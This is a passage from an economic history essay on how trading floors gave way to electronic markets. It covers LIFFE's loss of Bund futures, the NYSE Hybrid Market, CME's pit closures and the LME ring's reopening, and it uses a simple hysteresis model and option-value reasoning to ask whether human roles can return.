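If "summer" means July, the log-odds fell by 1.69 in eight months, or 0.21 a month. In April they fell by 0.60. A drop in share from 90% to 10% lowers the log-odds by 4.39, from 2.20 to −2.20. That would take about 21 months at the earlier rate (18 to 23, depending on which summer month is meant) and about seven at April's rate.

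Callaway (1998), in *Battle of the bourses*, had LIFFE's share falling from 75% to 10% in twelve months, which works out at 0.27 a month for the whole decline. The monthly figures are less smooth than any of these averages:

| Month | LIFFE's share | Log-odds | Fall per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 65% | 0.62 | | Pirrong |
| December 1997 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.02 | Pirrong |
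| January 1998 | 43.5% | −0.26 | 0.67 | The Independent |
| February 1998 | 39% | −0.45 | 0.19 | The Independent |
| March 1998 | 30% | −0.85 | 0.40 | Verity |
| April 1998 | 19% | −1.45 | 0.60 | Verity |
| May 1998 | 17% | −1.56 | 0.11 | Callaway (from volumes) |
| Early summer 1998 | 4% | −3.18 | 0.8 to 1.6 | The Independent |

These numbers come from different sources and don't fully agree. Verity's 70% looks high, since Pirrong's figures suggest something nearer 60% that summer. Pirrong also gives an average loss of 1.1 points a month during 1997, which would have left LIFFE with about 53% in December rather than 60%, but 60% fits better with the 17-point jump that followed. On either figure, the decline in 1997 was no more than 0.05 a month. The average of 0.2 up to March 1998 therefore combines a year of little change with a sudden change in January.

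### Why it sped up

The break coincided with DTB's fee cut, and Pirrong concluded that the cut determined when it happened. He estimated that in October 1997 an order for 100 contracts cost about $4 per contract less to trade in London, including its effect on the price, though his method probably exaggerates such gaps. DTB's market then deepened, and by January the same order cost 50 cents per contract less in Frankfurt for a trader who had reached the fee cap. Cost differences of about 3% were enough to move the market to Frankfurt.

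DTB could afford to charge less. Price Waterhouse estimated that executing a contract in a pit cost about three times as much as executing it electronically, because a pit needed runners and clerks as well as traders. But in the early 1990s DTB was too thinly traded to attract anyone except its sponsors, despite its lower costs. In Pirrong's account, the German banks kept it going until those lower costs could attract other traders.

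After January, LIFFE's loss of business led to further losses. Pirrong compared daily volume with how far a trade of a given size moved the price. Trades moved the price only slightly less on an exchange trading 200,000 contracts a day than on one trading 120,000, but much more on one trading 40,000. LIFFE could therefore lose a good deal of business without its remaining customers noticing. Below a certain volume, each departure made trading more expensive for everybody who stayed and gave them a reason to leave too. A former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange said an exchange has "already lost" when a rival reaches 45% of the market.

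Spreads, the usual measure of a market's health, gave almost no warning, staying level at LIFFE until its market share had dropped below 20%. Depth began to fall sharply in March, two months after DTB had taken the lead.

Well-informed people misjudged the speed of the change. Hodson recalled that the board had hardly noticed the small changes in market share before the Hanbury Manor meeting, and that what came next astonished even LIFFE's competitors. In January 1998, Sarkar and Tozzi's paper still rated open outcry as the best way to trade very active contracts. The Bund market had already tipped toward electronic trading by 30 January, when the Bank of England published *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998), a careful comparison of liquidity on the two exchanges.

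### Paris, and LIFFE's other pits

MATIF, the French futures exchange, began running its new electronic system alongside its pits in April 1998, with screens open from 7 am to 10 pm, according to FX Markets' *Loose Change*. It had planned to let customers choose between the two. Brian Kaye, who chaired the brokerage Fimat, told Shirreff that because of strikes, brokers "had no choice but to close their teams within two days". Before September, the pensions magazine IPE had reported that all MATIF contracts had moved to the screen. The exchange switched to electronic trading and wound down its pits in less than five months.

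Strikes had made the Paris floor unreliable, so the two days brokers took to abandon it are weak evidence of how quickly they would otherwise have come to prefer the screen. The change was also expensive. MATIF made an operating loss of 120 million francs in 1998, after a profit of 64 million the year before, and a statement carried by Mondo Visione linked part of MATIF's net loss, which was larger, to the end of open outcry.

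LIFFE's short-term interest-rate futures are a better test. In May 1998, when LIFFE had lost nearly all its trading in Bund futures, a spokesperson for the exchange told Verity that the interest-rate contracts were too complex for any existing electronic platform. Traders often bought and sold contracts for several delivery dates at once, and pit traders were good at pricing these combinations. The claim was plausible, since LIFFE's volumes in these products had grown by 58% that year.

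The floor had a real advantage in these contracts, but it lasted only about eighteen months, until LIFFE built a system that could handle the combinations. LIFFE ran the system in parallel with the pits and expected the transition to take several months. On 25 October 1999, LIFFE (1999) announced that more than half of the business was already electronic, that the transfer had gone "faster than expected", and that the pits for these contracts would close after 19 November. Large customers had asked for a single platform because they didn't want trading split between two places over the turn of the millennium.

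### New York: slow, then faster by order of the exchange

*The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) puts the floor's share of NYSE volume at 70% in 1990–91, 55% in 1997, about half in 1999 and a little over 20% in June 2006. SuperDOT is said to have carried 90% by 1999, but that is a different measure, presumably because an order could arrive electronically and still trade with somebody on the floor. In log-odds, the share of LIFFE's Bund pit fell almost as much in April 1998 as the New York floor's did between 1990–91 and 1997.

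The floor's decline became noticeable in 2002, when the NYSE started selling OpenBook, a feed that let people off the floor see the limit orders waiting in each stock. Until then, access to those orders had been one of the advantages of being on the floor. OpenBook updated every ten seconds at first, then every five, and continuously from May 2006.

The NYSE then changed its rules by introducing the Hybrid Market, stock by stock, between 6 October 2006 and 24 January 2007. Before that, a specialist normally executed each trade by hand. Since 2000 customers had been able to ask for automatic execution, but only for limit orders of up to 1,099 shares, and they had to wait thirty seconds before sending another. Hybrid made automatic execution the default and raised the limit to a million shares. One reason for the change was a new SEC rule that stopped other markets from trading at worse prices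 than an exchange's quotes, but only if that exchange executed orders automatically.

Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that the average execution time for a market order fell from ten seconds to less than one. Ten seconds is long enough for a specialist to look at an order and for a broker to speak up, but a person can do very little in one second.

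In the two months around each stock's changeover, the floor's share of volume fell from 15% to 11%, a decline of about 0.18 a month in log-odds. Between early 1999 and June 2006, the average monthly decline had been below 0.02. The samples differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but the decline clearly became several times faster. By mid-2007 the floor's share was below 10%. Spreads widened relative to those on matched Nasdaq stocks, and Brogaard and colleagues later found a similar widening when the floor closed in 2020.

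The New York exchange waited 29 years to automate matching and then switched in under four months, but the wind-down of its floor roles never finished. Hybrid gave specialists algorithms and gave floor brokers electronic versions of the hidden orders they used to carry in their heads. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) give that name to automation that preserves a market's social structure. The exchange automated most of the manual work but kept the same firms and many of the same relationships, which allowed a few hundred people to remain on the floor in 2020.

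### Chicago: eleven years to close the pits

In mid-1998 Brian Kaye had a small bet with colleagues that Chicago would still have open outcry in ten years, and the city's futures pits lasted until 2015, seventeen years after the bet.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced electronic trading in normal hours in 1997 with the E-Mini, a smaller version of its S&P 500 future. Small E-Mini orders traded around the clock on Globex, the exchange's electronic platform. Trading on Globex overtook trading in the pits in 2004. The Chicago Board of Trade's corn, soybean and wheat contracts began trading side by side in the pit and on the screen only in August 2006. *Electronic versus open outcry trading in agricultural commodities futures markets* found that volume then moved to the screen, where trading cost less, although both venues still helped to set prices.

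By February 2015 open outcry was down to 1% of futures volume, and CME Group (2015) announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York. It later set the last day as 6 July. Open outcry had taken almost eleven years to fall from half the market to 1%, a decline of 0.035 a month in log-odds, or about a seventeenth of LIFFE's pace in April 1998. Scott Shellady, who had traded in both cities, told Morrison that Chicago pulled the plaster off "one hair at a time", while London did it in one day.

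The 1% was an average, and some pits were still busy. Using regulators' records of individual trades, Gousgounis and Onur (2016) found in *The Effect of Pit Closure on Futures Trading* that livestock pits had at times handled as much as 40% of their contracts' volume since 2012. The Treasury bond pits became busy every three months, when traders moved their positions from an expiring contract to the next one. Some of these traders objected to the closure because Globex could not handle the combinations they used. The published version, *The effect of pit closure on futures trading* (Gousgounis and Onur, 2018), suggests that trading costs rose for livestock and fell for Treasuries after the closure. In cattle and hogs, at least, CME closed pits that traders were still using and may have benefited from.

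Ownership of the electronic markets probably explains much of the contrast with London. LIFFE lost every Bund contract that left its pit in 1998 to another company, whereas contracts that moved from a CME pit to Globex stayed with CME, so CME could let its floor traders leave gradually. American exchanges also moved faster when an outside rival appeared. Madeline Boyd, who served on the executive committee of the New York Mercantile Exchange, told Morrison that the board allowed electronic trading alongside the pits because its main competitor "was gaining market share daily".

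New York's remaining options pits closed on 30 December 2016. Their volume had fallen by another 53% since the 2015 announcement, to 7,500 contracts a day, according to CME Group. Chicago kept its options pits and, for the time being, the S&P 500 futures pit.

### The clocks side by side

| Market | Serious competition begins | Wait (from 1977) | Switch | Wind-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bund futures, London | March 1996 | 19 years | 22 months | About 7 months |
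| MATIF, Paris | April 1998 | 21 years | Days or weeks | Under 5 months |
| Short-term rate futures, London | 1999 | 22 years | Months | Weeks |
| NYSE shares (matching) | October 2006 | 29 years | Under 4 months | Not finished |
| Chicago futures overall | 1997 | 20 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| Chicago grain futures | August 2006 | 29 years | Under 9 years, with the wind-down | Included in the switch |
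| Currencies and corporate bonds | No single date | Decades | Gradual | No floor to close |

The last row is the least precise. Dealers in currencies and corporate bonds mostly trade off-exchange, with clients and with one another, and people still arranged many of these trades by telephone or typed message decades after electronic systems became available. A large company may have dozens of bonds outstanding, most of which trade rarely, so a computer often has no opposite order to match. Currencies trade constantly, but each bank must decide whom it trusts to pay. Neither market has a dominant venue whose customers could all leave for another.

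The starting dates are debatable. If the wait is counted from each market's own first system, it shrinks to about five years for the Bund (from DTB's launch of the contract in 1990), five for Chicago (from Globex in 1992) and ten for LIFFE's interest-rate futures (from its after-hours system of 1989). The wait in Chicago would then be shorter than the switch. If serious competition for the Bund is dated from 1991, when the banks' agreement gave DTB a fifth of the market, the switch would have taken more than six years. The collapse from 60% to under 5% between December 1997 and July 1998 is the same whichever starting dates are used.

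An exchange's market share also doesn't show how many decisions humans were still making. The traders who took the Bund away from LIFFE were people at terminals, choosing their own prices. DTB's computer took over the matching. Cantillon and Yin point out that it also removed the need for a separate floor broker, since the broker who spoke to the client could now enter the order. Hodson says that growing numbers of LIFFE's locals found they could make a good living on the screen, although a trader quoted by The Independent expected only a quarter of the floor to try. Half of NYSE volume was electronic by 1999, but specialists were still posting the best quotes by hand until early 2003, as Hendershott describes in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity*. A timeline for the automation of quoting would start later than any in the table, and nobody recorded that change month by month.

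The best-known cases are the fast ones. Hodson concluded from LIFFE that old technologies in general can survive for a surprisingly long time and then disappear very quickly, and cited the London Stock Exchange's floor as another example. Pirrong, who looked at attempts to take business from established exchanges, thought DTB's success with the Bund was an exception. DTB's successor, Eurex, tried to take US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade, but by early 2005 it had won only a trivial share. Chicago had cut its fees before Eurex arrived, and no group of banks was ready to send Eurex their orders. Chicago kept the contracts, and its Treasury pits lasted until July 2015.

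## When delegation becomes irreversible

Nobody has reopened Chicago's Treasury futures pits since CME Group closed them in July 2015. That is weak evidence that the change was irreversible, because traders may simply not have wanted the pits back. People who call such a change irreversible can mean three different things:

- The role could return at a cost. An exchange could refit its floor and hire people without anyone else's agreement, much as the New York Stock Exchange reopened its floor in 2020 after two months.
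- The role could return only if many parties moved together. A futures pit is useless to the first trader who walks back into it.
- The role could not return, because no person can do the task at the required speed. Nobody can update quotes by hand in a market that responds to orders within milliseconds.

Testing the first claim means estimating the cost, and testing the second means counting the people who would have to move. The third depends on how quickly a person would have to act. Different claims can apply to different parts of the same job. In June 2020, for example, the staff of New York's designated market makers went back to running some auctions by hand, but they could not have resumed quoting by hand all day.

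### A model with two venues

Hysteresis is a change that does not undo itself when the conditions that caused it are undone. A small model shows how it can arise in a market. Traders choose between a floor, where people make the decisions, and a screen, where machines do. Each trader gains b times the share of other traders at the same venue, because a busier venue offers more liquidity. The screen also gives its users an extra advantage d, such as lower fees. If h is the share of other traders who are on the floor, then:

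gain on the floor = b × h

gain on the screen = b × (1 − h) + d

A trader prefers the floor when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

h > 1/2 + d / (2b)

The right-hand side is the tipping point. With a larger share than that, the floor attracts traders, and with a smaller share it loses them. Take b = 10, in dollars per order:

- If everyone is on the floor (h = 1), staying is worth 10 and leaving alone is worth d. The floor therefore holds until d exceeds 10.
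- If everyone has left (h = 0), going back alone is worth 0 and staying on the screen is worth 10 + d. Nobody returns alone unless d is below −10, meaning that the screen has become worse than the floor by more than the whole value of company.
- If d = 2, the tipping point is 1/2 + 2/20, or 60%. At exactly that share the floor is worth 6 and the screen is worth 4 + 2, which is also 6.

If d rises from 0 to 11, everyone leaves the floor, and nobody returns when d falls back to 0, even though the floor was full when d was 0 before. For any d between −10 and 10, where people trade depends on where they traded before.

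We can also use the model to calculate how many traders "many parties" means. If d falls to −2, everyone would be better off on a full floor, which is worth 10, than on a full screen, which is worth 8, but the first trader to go back would still get nothing. The tipping point is now 40%, so more than that share of the market would have to return at once. The same mechanism keeps traders on the floor at the start. At d = 2, a full screen is worth 12 to each trader and a full floor only 10, but nobody leaves alone, which helps to explain why exchanges waited decades to switch.

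Pirrong's figures for the Bund suggest that extra volume improves liquidity much more in a thin market than in a busy one. If the gain is therefore set at 10 times the square root of the share, the two extremes stay at 10 and −10, but the tipping point at d = 2 rises to 64% (10 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.6 = 2). This makes an established floor slightly easier to displace once it has begun to lose traders. LIFFE still had about 60% of Bund trading in December 1997, so a modest advantage for Frankfurt would have been enough to tip the market under either version.

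In the model, all traders are identical and each must choose one exchange. In practice, a few large banks can move trading from one exchange to the other by themselves, and a trader who belongs to both can try the other exchange with a handful of orders. Both differences make a collective return easier than it is in the model.

### Floors, seats and training

A sunk cost is money that can't be recovered, such as what an exchange spent fitting out a trading floor. This cost helps preserve the jobs on the floor while it exists, but makes them harder to bring back once it is gone. Suppose a floor costs $20 million to build and $8 million a year to run, and earns $10 million a year. An exchange that already has one will keep it, because it earns $2 million a year more than it costs to run. An exchange that has torn its floor out would need ten years of that surplus, ignoring interest, to pay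 for a new one.

Moving costs also widen the range of d in which where traders end up depends on where they started. If moving to the screen costs each trader the equivalent of 1 and moving back costs 6, the floor empties only when d exceeds 11, and it refills by itself only when d drops below −16.

The Independent reported that by the summer of 1998, LIFFE's shares, which carried the right to trade on its floor, had lost up to 75% of their value. This hurt the owners, but cheaper access to the floor would not stop traders from coming back. The people were harder to replace. One trader predicted that a quarter of the floor would go back to driving cabs, a quarter would retire and a quarter would be out of work. Recruiting beginners had been easy: one young man with a couple of A levels met an old schoolfriend in a pub and was working at LIFFE a week later. But he learned the job from the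 traders around him, and a reopened pit would have few experienced traders, whose skills might have faded.

Floor traders also lost influence. Shirreff blamed LIFFE's recent paralysis on the narrow outlook of the members who owned it. In June 1998 those members voted for changes that would turn the exchange into a for-profit company. As exchanges open their ownership to outsiders, fewer of the people who vote on a trading floor's future work there.

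### The speed barrier

A market maker who is slower than everyone else loses money even with good judgement. Say one bids $20.00 and offers at $20.10, and news then lifts the share's value to $20.20. Programs buy at $20.10 before the market maker can withdraw the offer, and the market maker loses ten cents a share. When there is no news, faster rivals quote slightly better prices and take the business, so the slow market maker trades mainly when the quote is wrong.

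People need roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see. According to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the agency thought in 2005 that enforcing price priority between markets over fractions of a second was not worth the cost, so it allowed a one-second window in which prices could flicker. By 2016 it was considering whether an exchange could deliberately slow orders at all, and it accepted only delays too short to impede access to a quote. IEX, the exchange that had raised the question, delayed orders by 350 millionths of a second.

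The required speed depends on how the market is organised. In the NYSE's closing auction, for example, arriving a millisecond earlier makes little difference to an order. If every venue traded only in auctions a few minutes apart, people could set prices again. An exchange that did this alone would probably lose the traders who want to deal immediately. No person can quote fast enough to compete in today's continuous market, but removing that barrier is partly a matter of getting many parties to change together.

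### The order protection rule

American law once favoured trading on the exchange floor. The exchanges' rule against "trade-throughs", trades at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, covered NYSE-listed stocks and applied even when the best price came from a person. Shorter (2005) explained in *Trade-Through Rule Reform* why some large investors objected. The NYSE handled about 80% of the trading in its own stocks and usually had the best quote, but people on its floor had up to 30 seconds to decide whether to honour it. Its automatic system handled only about 12% of its volume. Some investors would rather have paid a penny more per share for a fast and certain trade.

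In June 2005 the SEC adopted a replacement, Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, the order protection rule. It requires markets to have procedures designed to prevent trade-throughs, but it protects only automated quotations. To qualify, a quotation must be open to immediate execution by computer up to its full displayed size. The computer must also cancel any part of an order it can't fill, reply to the sender and update the quote, all without a person's help.

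Suppose someone on a trading floor offers shares at $20.01 and a computer on another market offers them at $20.02. Under the old rule, the second market could not simply ignore the better offer and sell at $20.02. Rule 611 allows it to do so unless the $20.01 offer is also automated. People may still quote by hand, but other markets no longer have to take those quotes into account.

The SEC's *Regulation NMS* (2005) justified the need for a rule against trading at a worse price than the best displayed partly with staff studies, which estimated that one trade in forty did so. It also argued that investors who leave limit orders want them executed quickly, without the slow and costly process for settling complaints under the old rule. At a hearing the year before, panellists had told the SEC that an automatic system must respond without any manual intervention. The exchanges' representatives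 conceded that combining such a system with an active trading floor would be a challenge.

The law did not start the change in New York. The NYSE filed its Hybrid Market plan on 9 February 2004, according to the SEC, and the Commission's first proposal for Regulation NMS is dated 26 February. The exchange no doubt knew what was coming, but the first proposal was milder than the one that followed. It would have let investors on automated markets bypass a floor's quote by up to five cents a share, and the December version removed this limit for manual quotes. Regulators were adapting to automated trading that already had customers, and their rule then raised d in the model by making it more expensive for an exchange to do without automation.

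The rule exempts the opening and closing auctions, where people on New York's floor still take part.

On 11 June 2026 the SEC voted unanimously to propose abolishing Rule 611 (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'*, Reuters). Paul Atkins, who now chairs the Commission, had dissented from the rule in 2005. Comments were due by 17 August (Sidley, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*). About 1,200 had come in by October, when the SEC's director of trading said a decision was likely in the first quarter of 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). The rule stays in force in the meantime.

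Abolishing the rule would also delete the definition of an automated quotation, but this would do little to help floor trading. The older rule that protected manual quotes would not return, and brokers would still have a duty to seek the best terms reasonably available, which favours quotes they can count on reaching. The SEC argues for abolition because markets have become so automated and interconnected. One academic at its roundtables compared the rule to scaffolding that can come down once the building stands.

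The SEC's forecast is an example of expected hysteresis, in which an effect outlasts its cause. Eight exchanges traded US shares in 2005, not counting Nasdaq, and 17 do now. Critics attribute part of the increase to Rule 611, because it obliges traders to pay attention to every exchange's best quote. Yet the SEC does not expect any exchange to close if the rule is removed. According to Gayed, it expects about four small or mid-sized brokers to disconnect from each of five small exchanges.

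### From the mechanisms to irreversibility

The case for irreversibility combines these mechanisms in five premises:

1. Traders gain from being where other traders are. The Bund's trading costs support this well.
2. A trader who goes back alone therefore loses by it, unless the machines' market has become much worse. This follows from the model, though less strictly for traders who can use both venues.
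3. Nobody brings enough traders back at once.
4. While the role is gone, the floor finds other uses and its people find other work, so restoring it gets more expensive.
5. Other traders and regulators adapt to the machines, so a person who returned would face a faster market and less helpful rules.

If all five hold, the role stays gone even after whatever drove it out has disappeared.

The premise that nobody can bring enough traders back is the most doubtful. In 1991, German banks agreed to supply business to Frankfurt's electronic Bund market, and a similar agreement could bring traders back to a floor. An exchange that owns both the floor and the screen can restore the floor role whenever it chooses. London's metal exchange reopened its trading ring in 2021 after more than a year of closure.

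American shares are a stronger case, because trading is now split among so many venues that no single owner could restore the specialist's old position. When the NYSE handled 80% of trading in its own listed stocks, its board could have moved most of that trading back to the floor. In January 2026 the three largest exchanges together handled just over 30% of all US share trading by value, and 47% of the volume in NYSE-listed stocks took place off exchanges.

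The last premise matters little for decisions that leave time to think. Neither faster programs nor Rule 611 prevents a person from running a closing auction or restarting trading in a share after a halt. The argument is therefore strongest for routine quoting in continuous trading.

### Perhaps the replacement is better

Economists call this kind of persistence lock-in and have debated it since the 1980s. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) argued that typists were stuck with an inferior keyboard because everyone had trained on it and manufacturers kept building it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur used a model to show that when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a few chance early choices can decide which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one.

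Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better keyboard was poor. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival layout, had been involved in the favourable tests. In a 1956 experiment for the US government, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who had extra practice. In a 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three kinds of persistence. The first is harmless, and people regret the second only in hindsight. In the third, which is the kind that matters for policy, people fail to adopt a better arrangement that is known and attainable. They thought the third kind was rare, because anyone who could organise the switch would profit from it.

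For trading floors, the objection is that a role may stay gone because the machine does the job better. An empty pit looks the same either way. Some situations would produce different results:

| Situation | If lock-in keeps traders on the screen | If the screen is simply better |
|---|---|---|
| Floor and screen run side by side, with most traders starting on the floor | Traders stay on the floor | The screen wins without a subsidy |
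| A large group goes back to the floor together | The group stays | The group drifts away again |
| The screen loses its advantage | Nobody returns | Traders return |
| A new market opens with no traders anywhere | Either could win | The screen wins |

In 1998 LIFFE's managers asked for a side-by-side test of floor and screen trading. John Foyle, the deputy chief executive, told Shirreff that the best test was to run both and see which one customers preferred. He saw no reason to discard the floor when it still outperformed the screen in short-term interest-rate contracts. Such a test favours whichever side starts with the traders, so a win for the floor would have proved little, but the screen won within months in 1999. LIFFE owned both, so no outside rival was subsidising the screen. Some large customers wanted a single platform, but that network effect could equally have kept them in the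 pit. The screen was probably better for short-term interest-rate contracts.

The Bund case is less clear. A LIFFE official told Shirreff privately that Frankfurt could not have won the contract without "a German national effort". The banks did support the German exchange while it was thinly traded. But a subsidy can help a better system past the tipping point as easily as a worse one, and pit trading was far more expensive than electronic trading.

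The evidence on a large group returning together comes from New York in 2020, when floor brokers regained nearly all their share of the closing auction within about two weeks. This is weak evidence that clients prefer a person, because the brokers had an exclusive right to change orders late. None of the stock exchanges founded in the United States since 2005 has opened a floor for trading shares, but that is also weak evidence of a preference for screens. Under Rule 611, a new exchange that quoted by hand would have lacked the protection that critics say keeps small exchanges in business.

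"Better" also depends on who benefits. Traders choose the venue that suits them, so d includes their own fees and delays but not how their presence affects everyone else's prices. Spreads widened while the NYSE floor was closed, and livestock trading became more expensive after CME closed its pits. In both cases, the screen may have been the better choice for each trader and still left the market worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that an exchange would then have a reason to keep its floor and charge for the benefit. The NYSE does this with its brokers' closing orders, but CME evidently did not think it worth doing for cattle.

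On the whole, lock-in is better at explaining when these changes happened and why nobody goes back alone than at explaining which side won. An established trading floor starts with all the traders, so an electronic market that draws them away without help must have a large advantage.

### What a way back is worth

If nobody can be sure that the machine is better, it may be worth paying to keep the human role for a while. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of land that can't be restored once it is built on. If people might later learn that the land was worth more untouched, leaving it alone for now has an extra value, called option value, because they can still act on what they learn. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty*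 (1994). A company may sensibly keep a loss-making operation going, since closing it means paying to start again if conditions improve.

For a trading floor, let c be the cost of keeping it open for another year and p the chance that the exchange will turn out to need it. V is what the floor would then be worth, and R is the cost of reopening it after a closure. Keeping it open gives pV − c on average. Closing it gives p(V − R), or nothing if reopening would cost more than the floor is worth. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when:

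c < p × (the smaller of R and V)

Suppose there is a 20% chance of needing a trading floor that would then be worth $40 million. If reopening it would cost $10 million, keeping it open is worth up to $2 million a year. If reopening would cost $30 million, keeping it open is worth up to $6 million. If so many parties would have to agree to reopen the floor that it could never happen, keeping it open is worth up to $8 million, because closing it gives up all of its expected value.

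The speed barrier has the opposite effect. If no person could do a task even with the floor intact, V is zero for that task, and paying people to stand by for it makes no sense. Standby staff are worth most where a person could still do the job but would be very hard to bring back, as with auctions or unusual trades. The formula also assumes someone will notice when the floor is needed. An exchange that never compares the machine's results with a person's is unlikely to use its option.

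Waiting to automate can close off choices too. By the time LIFFE introduced screen trading for the Bund, it had hardly any of that business left. Running the floor and the screen together would have preserved more choices than running either alone, but it would have meant paying for both.

An exchange also considers only its own share of V. If people on a floor improve prices for traders everywhere, most of the benefit goes to firms that pay the exchange nothing for it, while the exchange bears all of c. The exchange will close the floor sooner than traders as a group would want, unless they pay to keep it open or a regulator requires it to stay open.

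## When people came back

In January 2021 the London Metal Exchange (LME) proposed to close Europe's last open-outcry trading floor for good. Many of its users objected, and by September dealers were calling out prices there again, though for a much smaller part of the day's business. People who say that a human role "came back" may have any of four outcomes in mind:

- Full restoration: people get back the decisions they made before the machines took over, across roughly the same share of the market.
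- Smaller remit: people get back some of those decisions, and machines keep the rest.
- New niche: people start making decisions at a venue that never had them, usually for trades that machines handle badly.
- Emergency return: people take over for hours or days, and then the machines resume.

None of the cases below is a full restoration. The reopening of the NYSE floor in 2020 comes closest, since floor brokers soon regained nearly all their share of the closing auction. But they had been away for only nine weeks, and the job they returned to had already shrunk by early 2020 to a small part of what floor brokers did in 1985.

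Something similar happened in Chicago. CME Group shut all its remaining pits in March 2020. That August it reopened the pit for options on Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on short-term dollar interest rates, and in May 2021 it announced that most of the others would never reopen. The pits had the same owner and closed for the same reason, so the choice of which one to reopen probably reflects how its contracts were traded. Eurodollar options traders often dealt in combinations of several contracts at once, which are hard to match on a screen.

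### The London ring

The LME calls its trading floor the ring. Dealers sit there in a circle of red leather seats and trade each metal in five-minute sessions.

Before the pandemic, the ring produced two sets of prices that were widely used outside the exchange. The Official Prices come from the second session of the day, around noon, and buyers and sellers of physical metal use them in supply contracts. A cable maker might agree to buy 500 tonnes of copper at the Official Price on a given day, so a few dealers in London determine what it pays. The Closing Prices come at the end of the afternoon, and banks and funds use them to value their holdings.

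Metal contracts are also split across unusually many dates. The LME lists up to 200 for each metal and gives this as its reason for keeping open outcry. Suppose the cable maker has bought copper futures for 10 June and its shipment slips to 24 June. It needs to sell the 10 June contracts and buy 24 June ones, a trade called a carry. With 200 dates there are 19,900 pairs, and on most days nobody will have left an order for the pair the cable maker wants, but a dealer can ask everyone in the ring at once.

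On 18 March 2020 the exchange planned to move its dealers to a backup site in Chelmsford, as Markets Media reported, and to switch to electronic pricing five days later if the pandemic got worse. It did switch, and the ring closed for the first time since the Second World War, according to Desai and Onstad (2021).

The LME had already planned part of the change in 2019. Its *Trial of Electronic Closing Prices and Trade at Settlement Order Books* (2019) describes a plan to try electronic Closing Prices for some metals, along with the exchange's promise to keep setting Official Prices in the ring. The January 2021 proposal went much further and would have abolished the ring. Finextra's *LME plans to close iconic Ring trading floor* reports that Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, said the LME would not use the pandemic "as a pretext", but also that electronic pricing had served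 the market well.

The LME received 192 responses in two months, according to its *Outcomes of Discussion Paper on Market Structure* (2021). Chamberlain told Desai and Onstad that traditional participants and smaller physical users were on one side, and large merchants and financial firms on the other. In June the exchange decided to keep Closing Prices electronic permanently and to consult on returning the Official Prices to the ring. Argus' *LME will reopen ring in September* attributed the change of plan to strong reactions from participants other than financial institutions.

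In LME (2021), the exchange still held that determining Official Prices electronically would have the same benefits as electronic Closing Prices, and it attributed the alternative to the feedback it had received. The reversal therefore shows that a group of users could get a human role restored, but it is much weaker evidence on whether people set better prices.

The second consultation drew only 12 responses, mostly from Category 1 members, the firms entitled to deal in the ring. The LME announced that eight of the nine Category 1 members supported the plan, and the ring reopened on 6 September 2021 after being closed for more than seventeen months. The exchange ended up roughly where it had been heading in 2019, with Closing Prices set electronically and Official Prices set by people.

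As noted earlier, nobody wants to be the first to return to an empty floor. When the LME brought its dealers back, it tied the Official Price to the second session and kept attendance compulsory for that session alone, which gave all the dealers a reason to turn up for the same five minutes. The other sessions continued with voluntary attendance. For a year, the exchange also let ring members trade electronically at the discounted ring fee while the Closing Prices were being set. The LME could set these rules because it owned both the floor and the electronic market, whereas LIFFE could not have ordered its Bund traders back from Frankfurt.

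After the ring reopened, its volumes were about 90% below their pre-pandemic level, Burton reports in *LME's metal trading hit lowest since 2010 despite record prices*. The exchange's total volume fell by only 4.7% in 2021, so most of the ring's lost trading had presumably moved to the screen and the telephone. Many brokers expected the ring to close for good before long.

Trading volume understates how much the dealers still decide, though. If the Official Price is $9,000 a tonne, that price applies to every delivery whose contract refers to it, however few lots the ring traded that day. By the measures used earlier for New York's floor brokers, the ring's share of trading collapsed, but much of its influence on physical metal prices returned.

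### Five years of expected closure

The exchange set two conditions for keeping the ring. It would move the Official Prices to the screen if ring membership fell below six, or if trading in the second session fell below 75% of the previous year's level. Reuters described both in August 2024, after Société Générale said it would leave the ring.

The volume condition uses a moving benchmark, so trading could shrink by 24% every year without ever meeting it. After five such years, only about a quarter of the trading would be left (0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25). The condition guards against a sudden collapse like LIFFE's. In a slow decline, the number of members is likely to matter first.

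About 30 firms dealt in the ring in the 1980s. The recent changes are easy to follow, thanks mostly to Hotter, in *Société Générale to leave LME floor but the ring goes on*:

| Date | Change | Ring members afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Triland Metals resigns after almost 50 years | 8 |
| January 2022 | Sigma Broking joins | 9 |
| July 2022 | ED&F Man's brokerage leaves, after Marex buys it | 8 |
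| August 2024 | Société Générale leaves | 7 |
| December 2024 | The exchange approves Clear Street | 8 |

The last entry comes from *Clear Street joins London Metal Exchange's open-outcry trading floor*, a report on Mining.com. The ring had eight members, and three would have to leave before the exchange moved the Official Prices out of it. Hotter thought that no firm would want to close the ring by leaving, which may keep members there a little longer than profits alone would.

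Those profits can't be large for every firm. A firm has to keep traders both in the office and on the floor, which an industry source told Reuters could cost $1 million a year. An executive at one of the eight firms said the ring was expensive but still made money. Société Générale had only about 6% of ring trading by one estimate, so it had less revenue to cover a similar cost.

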